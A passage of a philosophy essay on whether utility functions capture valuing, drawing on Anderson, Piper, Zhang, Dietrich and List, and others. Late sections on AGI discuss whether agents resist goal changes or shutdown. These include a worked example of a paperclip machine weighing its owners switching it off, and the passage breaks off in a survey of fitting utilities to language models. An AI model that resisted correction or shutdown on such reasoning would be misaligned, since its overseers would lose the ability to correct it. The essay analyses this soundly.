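Suppose Viktor runs the local waterworks and values the forest because it filters the town's water. Like Ines, he gives its survival a utility of 100 and a holiday a utility of 30, so he makes the same choice about his savings. But Ines reveres the forest. She lowers her voice under the oldest trees and would never nail a sign to one. Viktor nails signs to trees wherever his staff need them, and he does nothing wrong if use is the right way to value a forest. The two agree about every lottery in which the forest either survives or is lost, but their attitudes call for different conduct.

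Decision theorists will answer that the outcomes were too coarse. If we describe them more finely, the difference in conduct becomes a difference in utility:

| Outcome | Utility for Ines | Utility for Viktor |
|---|---|---|
| Forest survives untouched | 100 | 100 |
| Forest survives, with damage to the old trees | 80 | 100 |
| Forest lost, and a filtering plant replaces it | 10 | 100 |
| Forest lost, and nothing replaces it | 0 | 0 |

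This answer works for conduct, because whatever Ines does out of reverence, we can include her doing it in an outcome and give that outcome a suitable utility. On Anderson's theory, however, the new utilities represent Ines's choices but not the attitude those choices express. Suppose Tomás's quirk extends to damaged bark, so that he has the same four utilities as Ines. He leaves the trees alone just as she does, but he does so because of his quirk and does not revere them.

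If the forest burned, Ines would grieve and Tomás would not. We could add her grief to the outcomes by treating "the forest burns and she grieves" as a separate outcome, but its utility would only measure how much Ines wants to grieve. Suppose a drug would prevent her grief. She might pay for it, refuse it because she thinks the forest deserves to be mourned, or not mind either way. Her grief would have negative utility in the first case, positive utility in the second and zero utility in the third, but without the drug she would grieve in all three.

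Ines can also have a credence of 0.95 that she will grieve if the forest burns, and plan for that grief as she would plan for rain. Her credence is a prediction about her grief, but an explanation of why the grief would be apt has to mention the forest.

The decision theorist could concede all of this and say that a theory of choice need not describe emotions. The dispute would then be about whether attitudes such as reverence help determine which choices are rational. They seem to do so when a person faces a new situation. Suppose botanists ask to drill a pencil-thin core from the oldest tree to find out its age. Viktor only has to ask whether the tree will go on filtering water. Ines has to decide whether drilling would be an insult to the tree or a way of paying attention to it, and she may have no preference until she has decided. We can add an entry to her utility function afterwards,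 but her reverence, and her understanding of what reverence requires, produced that entry.

Utilities are better suited to deciding how much damage to accept for how much safety. Rangers want to cut a firebreak through the oldest grove, which would raise the forest's chance of survival from 0.5 to 0.9. By Ines's utilities, cutting is worth 0.9 × 80 = 72 and not cutting is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50, so she should agree to it. Someone might refuse out of reverence, but a theory of rationality that told her to do so would be a poor one, because refusing leaves the forest less likely to survive. Anderson can say that a person who cares about the forest wants it to survive, so refusing would express her care badly. But the idea of adequate expression does not tell us how large the gain in safety must be to justify the damage. On Ines's numbers, the firebreak is worth cutting if it raises the chance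 of survival above 0.625. Anyone who relies on adequate expression will need something like the 80 and the 100 to set such a threshold.

### Piper's objections

According to Anderson, a community decides through shared norms what counts as adequate expression. For example, one cannot honour someone where no gesture or way of speaking counts as honouring. She generalises from such cases, claiming that a person can value something in a particular way only in a social setting with norms for that way of valuing.

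Piper thinks this is much too strong. Honouring is unusual because it is close to a public ritual, like promising. Most attitudes are not like this, and people learn to hide many of them as they grow up. People also sometimes try to express an attitude and fail. Piper describes a television commercial in which a man takes a woman to a candlelit dinner and gives her what looks like a ring box. She is shocked to find a ceramic pin with a clown's face inside. He has broken the norms for expressing love, but he plainly values her.

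If valuing required shared norms, it would also be hard to explain how anyone invents a new form of expression. Anderson accepts that a society may lack norms for expressing what its members value, and says they should then invent some. Piper points out that they must already value these things for the new norms to express that.

Piper also criticises Anderson's account of which attitudes make sense. Anderson holds that an attitude makes sense if people would endorse it from a common point of view, which they try to reach by exchanging reasons under fair conditions, such as excluding no competent person and letting everyone criticise everyone else. Piper imagines a man who grew up in one culture, lives in another and commutes to a third. All three have treated him as an outsider. He has come to value solitude, silence and confronting his own mortality, and the people around him count his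 reasons for a way of life as reasons against it. He sees no way to make them understand and has stopped trying. Yet he can explain what he values, and why, in terms that *we* can follow.

Anderson could reply that her point of view is hypothetical, and that people who reached it would have listened to the outsider properly. Piper denies that even a hypothetical community's opinion matters. On her account, his values are rational if his experiences explain them, he can cite them as reasons for what he does, and they cohere with one another and with those experiences. The outsider can meet these conditions, but so could a consistent bigot whose hatreds grew out of his own life. Piper accepts that rational values may be morally unacceptable. Anderson hoped her theory would exclude such values, but a 1995 review of *Value in Ethics and Economics* in *Hypatia* argues that her social account of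 rationality can't rule out racism as neatly as she sometimes implies.

Piper still accepts that valuing includes a pattern of emotions and dispositions, so none of this supports the view that valuing is ranking. She says that parents who felt proud of their children's achievements but indifferent when the children were in danger would not value their children. She rejects only the claim that the pattern must be expressed in socially approved ways, so on her view Ines could revere the forest even in a town where nobody had heard of revering trees.

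### One-off, thin and thick valuing

Recent accounts of valuing are mostly less social than Anderson's, and many combine three elements: judging something to be good, being motivated to pursue it, and being open to emotions about it. Ke Zhang, in *Does valuing ice cream sandwiches make one a true gourmand and connoisseur*, argues that it also matters how these elements are connected. Zhang describes three people eating ice cream sandwiches in the same shop. All three think the sandwiches are good, and for the same reasons, such as that they are delicious.

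Peta is eating her sandwich because her friends bet that she would. She wants it and judges it to be good, but her reasons for wanting it are not her reasons for judging it good, and without the bet she would hardly ever buy one. Zhang calls this one-off valuing, and doubts that it is valuing at all. Peter comes every Sunday because the sandwiches are delicious, and he would be upset if his doctor forbade them. His judgment, desire and emotions all rest on the same reasons, and Zhang calls this thin valuing. Petra studies desserts, travels to try them, and thinks of herself as a connoisseur. Her valuing is also part of her practical identity, roughly who she is as someone who plans, acts and cares about things. This is thick valuing.

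Peta's case shows a problem with representing valuing by pairing a utility function with a set of beliefs about goodness. She has both, and on the day of the bet the strength of her desire for the sandwich might exactly match how good she thinks it is, but only by accident. In the case of Ines's neighbour, desire and judgment are connected, but in the wrong direction. Ines values the forest at least thinly, because the same features persuade her that it is good and make her want it to survive.

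Thick valuing is different from wanting something more strongly. On a hot afternoon, Peter might want an ice cream sandwich more than Petra does, and assign it a higher utility, without its being part of who he is. If Ines has organised her life around the forest, losing it would threaten her sense of herself, and we could not learn this from the utility of 100 alone.

It is less clear that valuing always includes a judgment that the thing is good. Zhang discusses the philosopher Robbie Kubala, who thinks people can value trashy television as a guilty pleasure without believing it is valuable. But judging something good is not enough for valuing it. In one of Zhang's examples, a music lover accepts on the authority of critics and teachers that death metal is good, but goes to several concerts and decides the headaches are not worth it, so she does not value death metal even though she judges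 it good.

Thick valuing also does not guarantee that a person's values are good, or even their own. Zhang borrows the character Jojo from the philosopher Susan Wolf. Jojo's father is a brutal dictator who has raised him in isolation to admire cruelty. Jojo judges cruelty to be good, pursues it for that reason, feels the corresponding emotions and builds his identity around it. Zhang accepts that Jojo thickly values cruelty, but says that Jojo does not act authentically, because he never had the chance to learn how to question what he was taught.

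### Whether every desire presents its object as good

Watson uses his examples to show that a person can want something without seeing any good in it. Other philosophers, perhaps beginning with Socrates, have denied this. If people always desire things "under the guise of the good", in the traditional phrase, utility might measure how good things seem to them, and the contrast between desiring and valuing could disappear.

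The simplest version holds that to desire something *is* to believe it good. This fits the fact that someone's judgment that she ought to go to a parents' meeting is often enough to move her to go. But this version also implies that the mother in Watson's example, who has an urge to drown her child, believes that it would be good to do so. It is hard to find any evidence of this belief apart from the urge itself. Lewis's proof also threatens the view if degrees of desire have to equal degrees of belief.

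Stampe and Oddie's view, that what we desire *appears* good to us, avoids both problems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they compare desire to a complex perception, such as seeing that somebody looks like Mikhail Gorbachev. A man can look like Gorbachev to you even when you know he isn't. Stampe argues that you can consistently say you believe something is good although it doesn't seem good to you, but not that you want it although it doesn't seem good to you.

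He also gives an example against explaining desire by action alone. A nervous tennis player believes that if she serves in a certain way she will double fault, and her nerves then dispose her to serve that way, even though she does not want to double fault. Stampe and Oddie can explain why she lacks this desire, since double faulting does not look good to her in any respect. But some philosophers offer an explanation that does not mention goodness. They say that a desire is a state whose *function* is to produce a certain action, and producing double faults is not part of the function of the player's belief.

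The appearance view works well for Ruth. She may still feel that divorce is wicked, and feel guilty at the thought of it, long after she has concluded that it is not, so it is natural to say that divorce still looks bad to her. The case of the mother in the bathroom is harder for the view to explain. A defender could suggest that silence looks good to her, but she could have silence by leaving the room, and her urge is to drown the child. Watson also considers whether the man who blames the devil for his sexual inclinations must at least admit that sex would be pleasant. Watson replies that it might not be for someone so anxious, and that pleasure is not obviously good when its object is worthless.

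The appearance view becomes true by definition if its defenders insist that whatever these people want must look good to them in *some* way, simply because they want it. We would then learn no more from hearing that something looks good to a person than from hearing that she wants it. Defenders face the same choice with the rat that wants to get away from a cat. The view is probably false of rats if safety can appear good to them only when they have some grasp of goodness. If being drawn towards safety is enough, "appears good" just means "attracts".

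Even if Stampe and Oddie are right, Tomás and Ines still differ in whether they believe the forest's survival is as good as it looks. Tomás wants the forest to survive, so on their view its survival must look good to him. But he thinks the appearance is misleading, as a stick half under water looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. Its survival also looks good to Ines, and she believes it is good. If utility measured how good things appear, the two could still have the same utilities for every outcome, and we would need Ines's beliefs to explain why she would be ashamed to stop caring and he would not.

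## What a utility function leaves out about reasons

Ines and Tomás differ in what they believe the forest merits, and their utilities don't show this difference. People also have reasons for their preferences that are unrelated to merit, and a utility function may leave those out too.

### Wanting one thing because of another

The philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of Miriam, who values being vaccinated against flu because she values being free of flu. A utility function can assign a number to each of these things, but he argues that it cannot represent the "because". On his account, vaccination gets its value from the difference it makes to Miriam's chances of having flu:

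V(vaccinated) = [V(no flu)P(no flu | vaccinated) + V(flu)P(flu | vaccinated)] − [V(no flu)P(no flu | not vaccinated) + V(flu)P(flu | not vaccinated)].

Suppose having flu is worth −100 to Miriam and not having it is worth 0, and she thinks that vaccination would lower her risk from 0.3 to 0.1. Vaccination is then worth −10 − (−30) = 20 to her. If she were immune to flu anyway, it would be worth nothing. (If she also wanted to be vaccinated for its own sake, we would add a term for that.)

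Noor dislikes flu just as much as Miriam does but thinks the vaccine is useless. Being vaccinated is still worth 20 to her, because she likes to have had every vaccination there is. If we list only the value of being vaccinated and the value of avoiding flu, the two women have the same list. But if a trial showed that the vaccine doesn't work, Miriam's 20 would fall to 0 and Noor's would stay at 20.

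De Font-Reaulx writes about artificial systems that learn what people want by observing them. Many use inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that would explain a person's behaviour. If such a system observes Miriam getting vaccinated, it may infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself, as Noor does. It would then have no basis for predicting that she will keep away from a coughing colleague. People often make this kind of prediction about one another. De Font-Reaulx does not know Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is confident that the cousin does not want a scorpion in his bedroom tonight, because it would threaten other things he presumably values, such as his health. To support such inferences, de Font-Reaulx proposes a Bayesian network, a diagram of how a person thinks things affect one another, with a probability for each effect.

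Expected utility theory already contains much of this information, because it combines utilities with credences. We only have to assign the utilities to full outcomes:

| Outcome | Utility for Miriam | Utility for Noor |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated, no flu | 0 | 20 |
| Vaccinated, flu | −100 | −80 |
| Not vaccinated, no flu | 0 | 0 |
| Not vaccinated, flu | −100 | −100 |

For Miriam, vaccination has an expected utility of −10 and going without it has an expected utility of −30. Noor thinks her risk of flu is 0.3 either way, so vaccination has an expected utility of 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × (−80) = −10 for her, and going without it has −30. The two women have the same totals but different utilities and credences. Miriam's utilities depend only on whether she gets flu, so she must want the vaccine for its effects. De Font-Reaulx accepts that Jeffrey's decision theory can represent her case, so his complaint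 applies to models that keep only the totals.

In the blog post *Dietrich and List on reasons*, Schwarz describes a similar reason. You carry an umbrella because it is raining, but what you care about is staying warm and dry, so the rain affects your credences and need not affect your utilities.

### The properties people care about

Other reasons aren't about results. Ada, a councillor, wants a piece of land to become a public forest because the forest would be wild. Wildness would be a feature of the forest, not one of its effects, so we can't find this reason in Ada's credences about causes and effects.

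Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so preferences are not the basic facts about what people value. People often do this by applying thick evaluative concepts, such as cruelty and courtesy, which both describe a thing and evaluate it. They suggest that models of human choice should learn such concepts as "input features" to people's decisions. They object that expected utility theory doesn't explain how reasons shape preferences or specify which preferences are acceptable.

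In *Decision Theory and Folk Psychology*, Pettit (1991) defended, as part of our ordinary understanding of one another, the idea that people desire a prospect for the properties it would have. If he is right, a theory that starts with a ranking of prospects leaves out the desires for properties that produced the ranking.

The simplest way to add those desires is to give a weight to each property a person cares about and define the utility of an outcome as the total weight of the properties it has. Suppose Ada gives wildness a weight of 2 and public access a weight of 1, and another councillor, Ben, reverses the weights.

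| Use of the land | Wild | Open to the public | Utility for Ada | Utility for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public forest | yes | yes | 3 | 3 |
| Private wilderness | yes | no | 2 | 1 |
| Public park | no | yes | 1 | 2 |
| Private car park | no | no | 0 | 0 |

If the council considers only the public forest, the public park and the private car park, Ada and Ben rank them in the same order and would vote the same way on any two. But if a landowner offers to create a private wilderness, Ada prefers it to the public park, while Ben prefers the public park.

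### A ranking of reasons

A sum over features treats each property as always counting for the same amount, which is sometimes false. Public access, for example, might count in favour of a forest but against a nesting site. *A reason-based theory of rational choice* (Dietrich and List, 2013) offers a more general model that ranks whole sets of reasons instead of giving each reason a weight.

They call a proposition a motivating reason if it can affect the agent's preferences for the things of which it is true. Let *M* be the set of reasons that motivate her at a given time. A weighing relation, written ≥, ranks sets of reasons. The central definition is that she likes *x* at least as much as *y* if and only if

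{*R* in *M* : *R* is true of *x*} ≥ {*R* in *M* : *R* is true of *y*}.

To compare two alternatives, we collect the motivating reasons that are true of each and see which collection ranks higher. Ada's weighing relation puts "wild and public" first, then "wild" alone, then "public" alone, and the empty set last. When both properties motivate her, this ranking gives the order in the table.

Dietrich and List prove that an agent has such a relation if and only if her preferences satisfy two axioms:

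- She is indifferent between two alternatives if the same motivating reasons are true of both.
- Her preference between two alternatives does not change when new reasons begin to motivate her, if none of the new reasons is true of either alternative.

The second axiom seems to have counterexamples. Suppose a man prefers McDonald's to an organic vegan restaurant, and neither serves wine. He then starts to care whether there is Bordeaux with dinner, which makes him more sophisticated about food, and he comes to prefer the vegan restaurant. Dietrich and List answer that he must also have become motivated by a second reason, that the food is sophisticated. That reason is true of one of the restaurants, so the axiom allows his preference to change.

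The theory connects an agent's preferences at different times. Suppose Ada stops caring about wildness, so that only public access motivates her. She becomes indifferent between the public forest and the public park, and between the private wilderness and the car park. With only utility functions, we would have one function before the change and another after it. On Dietrich and List's theory, one weighing relation explains her preferences at both times, because only the set *M* has changed. They use the theory to describe a businessman who survives a plane crash and comes to prefer a life of charity to a life of making money. The main change is that new reasons motivate him, though he may also have learned some new facts.

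Transitive preferences can even come from reasons that are ranked in a cycle. In another of their examples, the only cars on sale are a Hummer (fast and big), a Beetle (fast and environmentally friendly) and a Hybrid (big and environmentally friendly). When only speed and size motivate the buyer, she prefers the Hummer to the Beetle and the Beetle to the Hybrid, so being fast outranks being big. When only size and environmental friendliness motivate her, being big outranks being environmentally friendly. When only environmental friendliness and speed motivate her, being environmentally friendly outranks being fast.

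The buyer's weighing relation is cyclic, so fixed weights on the properties can't explain her preferences. Yet in any one state of mind she ranks the three cars consistently, and a utility function can represent that ranking. The cycle is possible only because every car has exactly two of the properties. If there were also a car that was only fast, one that was only big and one that was only environmentally friendly, she would have to rank those three consistently whenever all three properties motivated her.

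### Motivation and justification

Dietrich and List's theory includes motivating reasons, which a utility function leaves out, but a reason can motivate a preference without justifying it. Their example is a policy maker who supports invading an oil-producing country because the invasion would make cheap oil available. The prospect of cheap oil explains his preference, but hardly any theory of just war would count it as a justification. To cover justification, they replace the reasons that motivate the agent with normative reasons, so that their formula gives the preferences she ought to have. The theory does not determine which reasons are normative or how to weigh them.

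It is also deliberately neutral about what a weighing relation is. The relation may consist of judgments about which combinations of reasons are better, or of dispositions to prefer some combinations to others. Ines's relation is presumably of the first kind and Tomás's of the second, but the formula is the same for both. Similarly, we would remove the same proposition from *M* whether Ines stopped caring about the age of the trees because of an argument or because of a pill.

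Schwarz also raises the problem of how to tell which properties belong in the model. Suppose you prefer coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste, and the café serves coffee in red cups and tea in blue ones. A model in which you care only about the colour of the cup predicts your choice correctly, although the colour isn't your reason. We could stipulate that only the properties that are your reasons count. But Schwarz points out that we would then be using the idea of a reason to build the model, so we could not use the model to explain what a reason is.

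### What a complete ranking reveals

A defender of utility functions can reply that these examples leave out too many outcomes. Offering you tea in a red cup and coffee in a blue one would show whether you care about the colour. Ada and Ben seemed alike only because we hadn't asked them about the private wilderness. We don't need that option to distinguish them if the numbers in the table are utilities in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense. An even chance of the public forest or the car park has an expected utility of 1.5 for both councillors. Ada prefers this gamble to the park, which is worth 1 to her, while Ben prefers the park, which is worth 2 to him. So their utility functions differ, and the difference reflects their reasons.

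Thoma's *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2021) gives some support to a version of this reply. She points out that decision theory deals with preferences between finely described outcomes, such as drinking coffee in the morning when one isn't running late and there is enough left for one's flatmate. The reasons people give are much coarser, such as wanting some coffee. So we can't infer an agent's reason from a single preference, only from a pattern of preferences. If someone takes the coffee whenever there is plenty and leaves it whenever there isn't, she probably cares about her flatmate.

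Ada may never have thought about a private wilderness. The defender will say that she *would* prefer it to the park if she considered it. This is plausible, but we believe it because we know that she cares more about wildness than about public access. In that case her reasons explain her utility for the wilderness, and we can't discover them by looking up a utility that hasn't been recorded. This is why de Font-Reaulx thinks that a system that learns people's values needs to represent the connections between them. Nobody can observe a person's choices about every possible outcome, and some preferences, such as not wanting scorpions in the bedroom, have never been revealed by most people's choices.

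The defender can accept this but still hold that the complete utility function would contain the information. An observer who knows only a few of Ada's preferences needs her reasons to predict the others, but someone who knew how she ranked every possible outcome would have no preferences left to predict, unless she changed her mind.

### The same ranking with different grounds

Even a complete ranking of outcomes would miss one kind of difference in people's reasons. Suppose two gardeners, Cleo and Dov, both like triangular flower beds. Cleo prefers beds with three equal sides because she cares about the sides, while Dov prefers beds with three equal angles because he cares about the angles. A triangle has equal sides if and only if it has equal angles, so they would agree about every possible flower bed. They have the same utility function however many outcomes we include, even though their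 reasons differ.

Dietrich and List define a proposition as the set of alternatives of which it is true, so in their theory "the sides are equal" and "the angles are equal" would be one reason. But they note that their results also hold if reasons are sentences, in which case these are two reasons. This richer model can record the difference between Cleo and Dov, but we would still have to ask them about their reasons, because we could not infer the difference from how they rank flower beds.

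Moral disagreements can have the same structure. In *What Matters and How it Matters*, Dietrich and List (2017) discuss moral theories that agree about which acts are permissible but explain why in different ways. Parfit argued that the best versions of consequentialism, Kant's ethics and T. M. Scanlon's contractualism largely agree in this way, like climbers going up different sides of the same mountain. Suppose Ada and a third councillor, Carla, rank every use of land in the same way. Ada thinks land should be open to the public because everyone could rationally will that owners keep it open. Carla thinks it should be open because the people shut out could reasonably reject any rule that let owners close it. If these two tests always favour the same uses of land, Ada and Carla will always make the same choices about land.

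We could separate Ines from Tomás by including in the outcomes whether wildness really has merit, as models of uncertainty about what is good do. Ines would then rank "the forest survives and its wildness has merit" above "the forest survives and its wildness has none", while Tomás, who doesn't care about merit, would be indifferent between them. But this would not separate Ines from a man who wants there to be wild places with merit in the way that a collector wants rare stamps, and who sees nothing in favour of wanting this. Whatever we add to the outcomes, someone else could rank them exactly as Ines does for a different reason, or for no reason, and the same utility function would describe both people.

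### Whether the difference matters

Philosophers disagree about how much such differences matter. According to Dietrich and List, Dreier thinks that little is at stake when two moral theories give the same verdict on every act. They compare his view to instrumentalism about science. Instrumentalists hold that a theory's main purpose is to fit the observations, so they see little point in asking which of two theories is true if both fit all the observations equally well. Douglas Portmore disagrees with Dreier because he thinks a moral theory should explain what makes acts right as well as identify which acts are right. Dietrich and List side with Portmore. They think it is legitimate to ask what makes one option better than another, and a ranking does not answer that question.

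This debate is about moral theories, but there is a similar one about agents. Economists who treat preferences as redescriptions of choice deliberately leave out the causes of choice, and Thoma thinks they are right to. People act from habit, impulse, a sense of obligation or long deliberation, and researchers have also applied decision theory to rats and pigeons. A theory that doesn't specify motives can cover all of these cases. But Thoma also thinks that satisfactory explanations of what people do appeal to attitudes more basic than the theory's preferences, and that we can infer these attitudes from the preferences. Cleo and Dov show that this inference can fail, although people with exactly the same preferences must be rare.

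De Font-Reaulx's reason for caring about the "because" does not apply to this last kind of difference. He wants to predict what people will value, and we should make the same predictions about two people as long as they rank every outcome alike. The difference matters if one of them changes her mind. Suppose someone persuades Carla that people could not reasonably reject being shut out if the owners paid them enough. Carla may then stop minding whether land is open. Ada's view never depended on what people could reasonably reject, so she may hear the same argument and keep her ranking.

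A defender could treat this as one more pattern in behaviour and describe each woman with a family of utility functions, one for each set of arguments she might accept. That would distinguish Ada from Carla, but the defender would be conceding that no single function does. The approach also resembles Dietrich and List's theory, which assigns an agent a different set of preferences for each set of reasons that might motivate her.

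Grounds also matter when we assess people's preferences. Dietrich and List call a preference *justifiable* if some acceptable set of reasons, acceptably weighed, would lead to it. It is *justified* only if the agent's own reasons and her way of weighing them are acceptable. If the age of the trees and the creatures living among them are good reasons to protect the forest, Tomás's preference for its survival is justifiable. But those aren't his reasons, so his preference is not justified, whereas Ines's is.

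## What follows for utility functions as models of agents

Whether the missing grounds are a fault in a utility function depends on how the function is used. An economist may use one to summarise what a person would choose, a philosopher or psychologist to measure a state of the person's mind, and an engineer to give a machine its goal. Ines's 100 and 30 could be used in all three ways: to summarise her choices about the forest and the holiday, to measure how strongly she wants each, or to set how far a robot will risk one for the other.

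### Summary, measure and goal

A utility function used only to summarise choices is correct if it matches them, so an economist can grant that Ines and Tomás have different reasons and still give them the same function. One objection that does apply to such summaries is that they depend on how we divide outcomes. Maurice's choices have a utility function if we count "home" as two outcomes, but not if we count it as one. If we may divide outcomes however we like, everything has a utility function. Even a stone rolling down a hill maximises the function that assigns 1 to rolling and 0 to staying put. Another objection is that a ranking can have gaps. Someone who doesn't rank the forest against the concert hall, even as equals, needs a set of functions rather than one.

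A measure of a mental state can be wrong even if it matches every choice. The numbers that fit Ruth's choices rank staying in her marriage above leaving, but they poorly represent what she thinks worthwhile. How many of the earlier objections apply depends on which state we want to measure. Leaving out Ines's grief and her reasons is a serious omission if we want to measure how she values the forest, but not if we want to measure how strongly she desires it.

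A machine's goal need not match anyone's choices or feelings, because we judge it by what will happen if the machine pursues it. We can set a robot to collect stamps without believing that it values them. But a goal can still be bad because it leaves out the reasons for valuing something. Suppose Miriam's assistant program has only one instruction about her health, which is that being vaccinated against flu has a utility of 20. The program will keep booking vaccinations even after a trial has shown that the vaccine doesn't work.

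### Reading a mind off a representation theorem

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that a representation theorem cannot by itself show that a utility function summarizing an agent's choices also measures something in the agent's mind, though many writers have hoped it could. The theorems they discuss derive both credences and utilities from preferences alone. But an agent who can be represented as having certain credences and utilities may not actually have them, just as a cash machine can be represented as a human teller without being one.

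A person's preferences can also fail to match their credences and utilities. Suppose Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now believes that one act will put Irene Adler in danger, and he wants her in danger, but he prefers the act that keeps her safe. The theorem still assigns him his old credences and utilities, because it derives them only from his preferences.

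One can doubt that the case is possible, because if Holmes never does anything to endanger Adler, it is hard to say what his wanting her in danger consists in. Meacham and Weisberg accept that a law of psychology, or the idea of wanting itself, might rule the case out, but they point out that anyone who says so is adding an assumption to the theorem. They argue that if this assumption is empirical, the evidence is against it. People often act against what they know to be in their interest, and beliefs and desires are tied to anger, fear and memory as well as to preference. Someone who knows that cockroaches are harmless may still leave the room rather than brush one off her desk. If the assumption is not empirical, they think the resulting view is uninteresting. For example, we could stipulate that "utility" means whatever number the theorem assigns, but this would teach us nothing about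 wanting.

They think this also weakens the theorem as a defence of maximising expected utility. Showing that some probabilities and utilities fit Ines's preferences does not show that she should act on the ones she actually has. They propose instead to treat credence and utility as theoretical notions that come from everyday talk of confidence and desire, and to let psychologists find out how well these notions work. On this approach, Ines's choices are evidence about her utilities, and her grief and explanations can be too.

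This leaves open whether a preference is itself a mental state. Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, says it is. He thinks economists use "preference" for a person's ranking of alternatives by everything she considers relevant to her choice, and that such a ranking can't simply be a pattern of choices. In many games, one player's move determines which outcomes the other player can choose among. To move well, the first player needs preferences among those outcomes, although she will never get to choose among them. And if someone takes tea because she wrongly believes the coffee has run out, that doesn't mean she prefers tea.

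Johanna Thoma defends the opposing view, revealed preference theory, and denies that decision theory needs a mental notion of preference. A supporter of that view could deal with games by counting what a player *would* choose if the choice were hers. The coffee example is harder for the view, because we can't infer a person's preference from her choice without knowing what she believes. Erik Angner thinks economists need no definition of preference, and that Hausman's commits them to the theory that people form preferences by weighing all the relevant considerations. Hausman answers that an evaluation, in his sense, is only a ranking that influences choice, and may rest on a whim. That makes his view easier to defend, but it also means that Tomás's quirk counts as an evaluation. If Hausman is right, Ines's preference is in her mind, but we still don't know whether she has it because she thinks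 the forest is good.

### Desiring without valuing

Critics of expected utility theory sometimes argue that an agent with a utility function merely desires things and does not value them. The argument assumes that the function describes everything in the agent's mind that bears on what it cares about. Ines's case shows that this assumption can be false, because she has a utility function and also values the forest. Her function leaves out her judgment that the forest merits care, but that omission doesn't imply that she makes no such judgment.

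Stones and cash machines have utility functions too, so having one does not show even that an agent *desires* things. Something in the agent must also produce its behaviour in roughly the way that desires do. We might know this about the paperclip machine from its program. If the program contains only a count of paperclips, a way of predicting the count and a rule for picking the act with the highest prediction, it is reasonable to say that the machine pursues paperclips without valuing them. An outsider who had only the machine's utility function could not tell this.

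### Fixed goals

A utility function describes an agent's preferences at a particular time. In Broome's example, a woman whose tastes shift from excitement to comfort has a utility function at every age, but it keeps changing. To infer that an agent has fixed goals, we need the premise that one function describes it throughout the period in question. We could easily satisfy this premise by including the woman's age as a variable in a single function that covers her whole life, but a "fixed goal" of that kind is compatible with any change in what she pursues.

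Writers on artificial general intelligence (AGI), machines that could do most of what people can do, often assume fixed goals in a stronger sense. The blogger nostalgebraist challenged this assumption in *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*. On the usual picture, as nostalgebraist describes it, a machine has many particular skills, such as inferring what people are thinking, and a single final goal that directs them. Nothing the machine learns by using these skills can change the goal. A machine built this way would avoid influences that might change its goal, but that is no reason to expect machines to be built this way.

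One reader suggested that goals start out unstable and become stable, because an agent that keeps to one goal steers the future more effectively. For example, if Alice becomes a werewolf at every full moon, human Alice will want to chain up the werewolf or find a cure. Or the two may agree to become a single agent whose utility function is a compromise between theirs, so that neither wastes effort on things the other will undo. But this argument assumes that each Alice has a definite goal, understands the other and can change herself. Most people who diet in the morning and snack at night live with a similar conflict without resolving it.

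Another reply was that an agent can have large effects only if its actions build on one another, which makes its behaviour look more like the pursuit of one goal. This is plausible while a project lasts, but it doesn't imply that the agent will pursue the same goal afterwards. An architect may finish a cathedral and take up fishing. The reader who made this point also conceded that no theorem shows that agents without a consistent goal must rewrite themselves, and suggested that agents that settle for what is good enough may be an exception. The same reader added that many worries about AGI don't depend on fixed goals, because a mind that keeps changing its aims will still want things that are useful for most aims, such as money and computing power.

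Other replies denied that learning systems have discrete goals of the kind the usual picture requires. On this view, different values guide a system in different situations, and new situations call for new values. Someone brought up not to steal or kill may find that these rules don't help her decide which charity to support. She tries classical utilitarianism, notices that it sometimes recommends stealing, and keeps only the part that fits her older values. Her existing values have guided the change in her goals.

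These are all claims about how training and self-modification work. Some may be true of future machines, but we can't derive any of them from the fact that an agent's preferences obey the axioms.

### Resisting a change of goals

Ines refused the pill that would end her care for the forest. In one reader's version of the story, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people. Concluding that anything with a utility function will resist having its goals changed requires at least three premises: the agent judges the change by its present utilities, it expects its changed self to do worse by them, and it would get nothing in return that makes up for the loss.

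Each of these can fail. An engineer can retrain a system without the system evaluating the change. A machine might also assign high utility to its owners being able to revise its goals. And an agent may accept a change because of its consequences. Suppose the paperclip machine will make a million paperclips if it keeps its goal and stays on, but there is a 0.5 chance that its owners will switch it off before it makes any. If it accepts a new goal that they like better, it will still make 700,000 as a by-product. Refusing has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 500,000, so it accepts. Even an agent that ranks a change lower than keeping its goal may be unable to prevent it.

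The inference also conflates changing goals with learning what is good. The reader who told the story about Gandhi called utility maximisers inherently dogmatic, because each utility function ranks every rival below itself. The reader recommended instead the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal for a machine that is uncertain what its utility function should be and learns this from people. For example, such a machine might assign a 95 per cent probability to fetching coffee being worth +1 to the people it serves, and a 5 per cent probability to a misunderstanding so bad that the true value is −10²⁵. The expected utility of fetching the coffee is then about −5 × 10²³, so the machine doesn't fetch it and looks for a safe way to find out more.

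This machine still fits expected utility theory. Its goal is always to do what people want, but its beliefs about what they want change. Ines is in the same position when she is unsure whether great age gives trees merit. An argument changes her credences but not her utilities for fully described worlds, which is why she would pay to hear one but refuses the pill.

So whether a utility maximiser resists correction depends partly on whether it treats the correction as information. An agent that is certain of its evaluative beliefs expects to learn nothing from correction, and will see any attempt at persuasion as tampering. An agent that is uncertain may still distrust the person correcting it. Ines would listen to an ecologist but not to a hypnotist, and she might not know whether to trust a very charming ecologist, whose charm could sway her regardless of the evidence.

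### Language models and their choices

Researchers have recently begun to fit utility functions to the answers of large language models. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, ranging from "You receive a pet parrot" to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They asked about each pair repeatedly and in both orders, since a model may favour whichever option comes first.

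The answers were not perfectly consistent, so Mazeika and colleagues treated the utility of each outcome *x* as a quantity that varies from one occasion to the next, with mean μ(*x*) and variance σ²(*x*). The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

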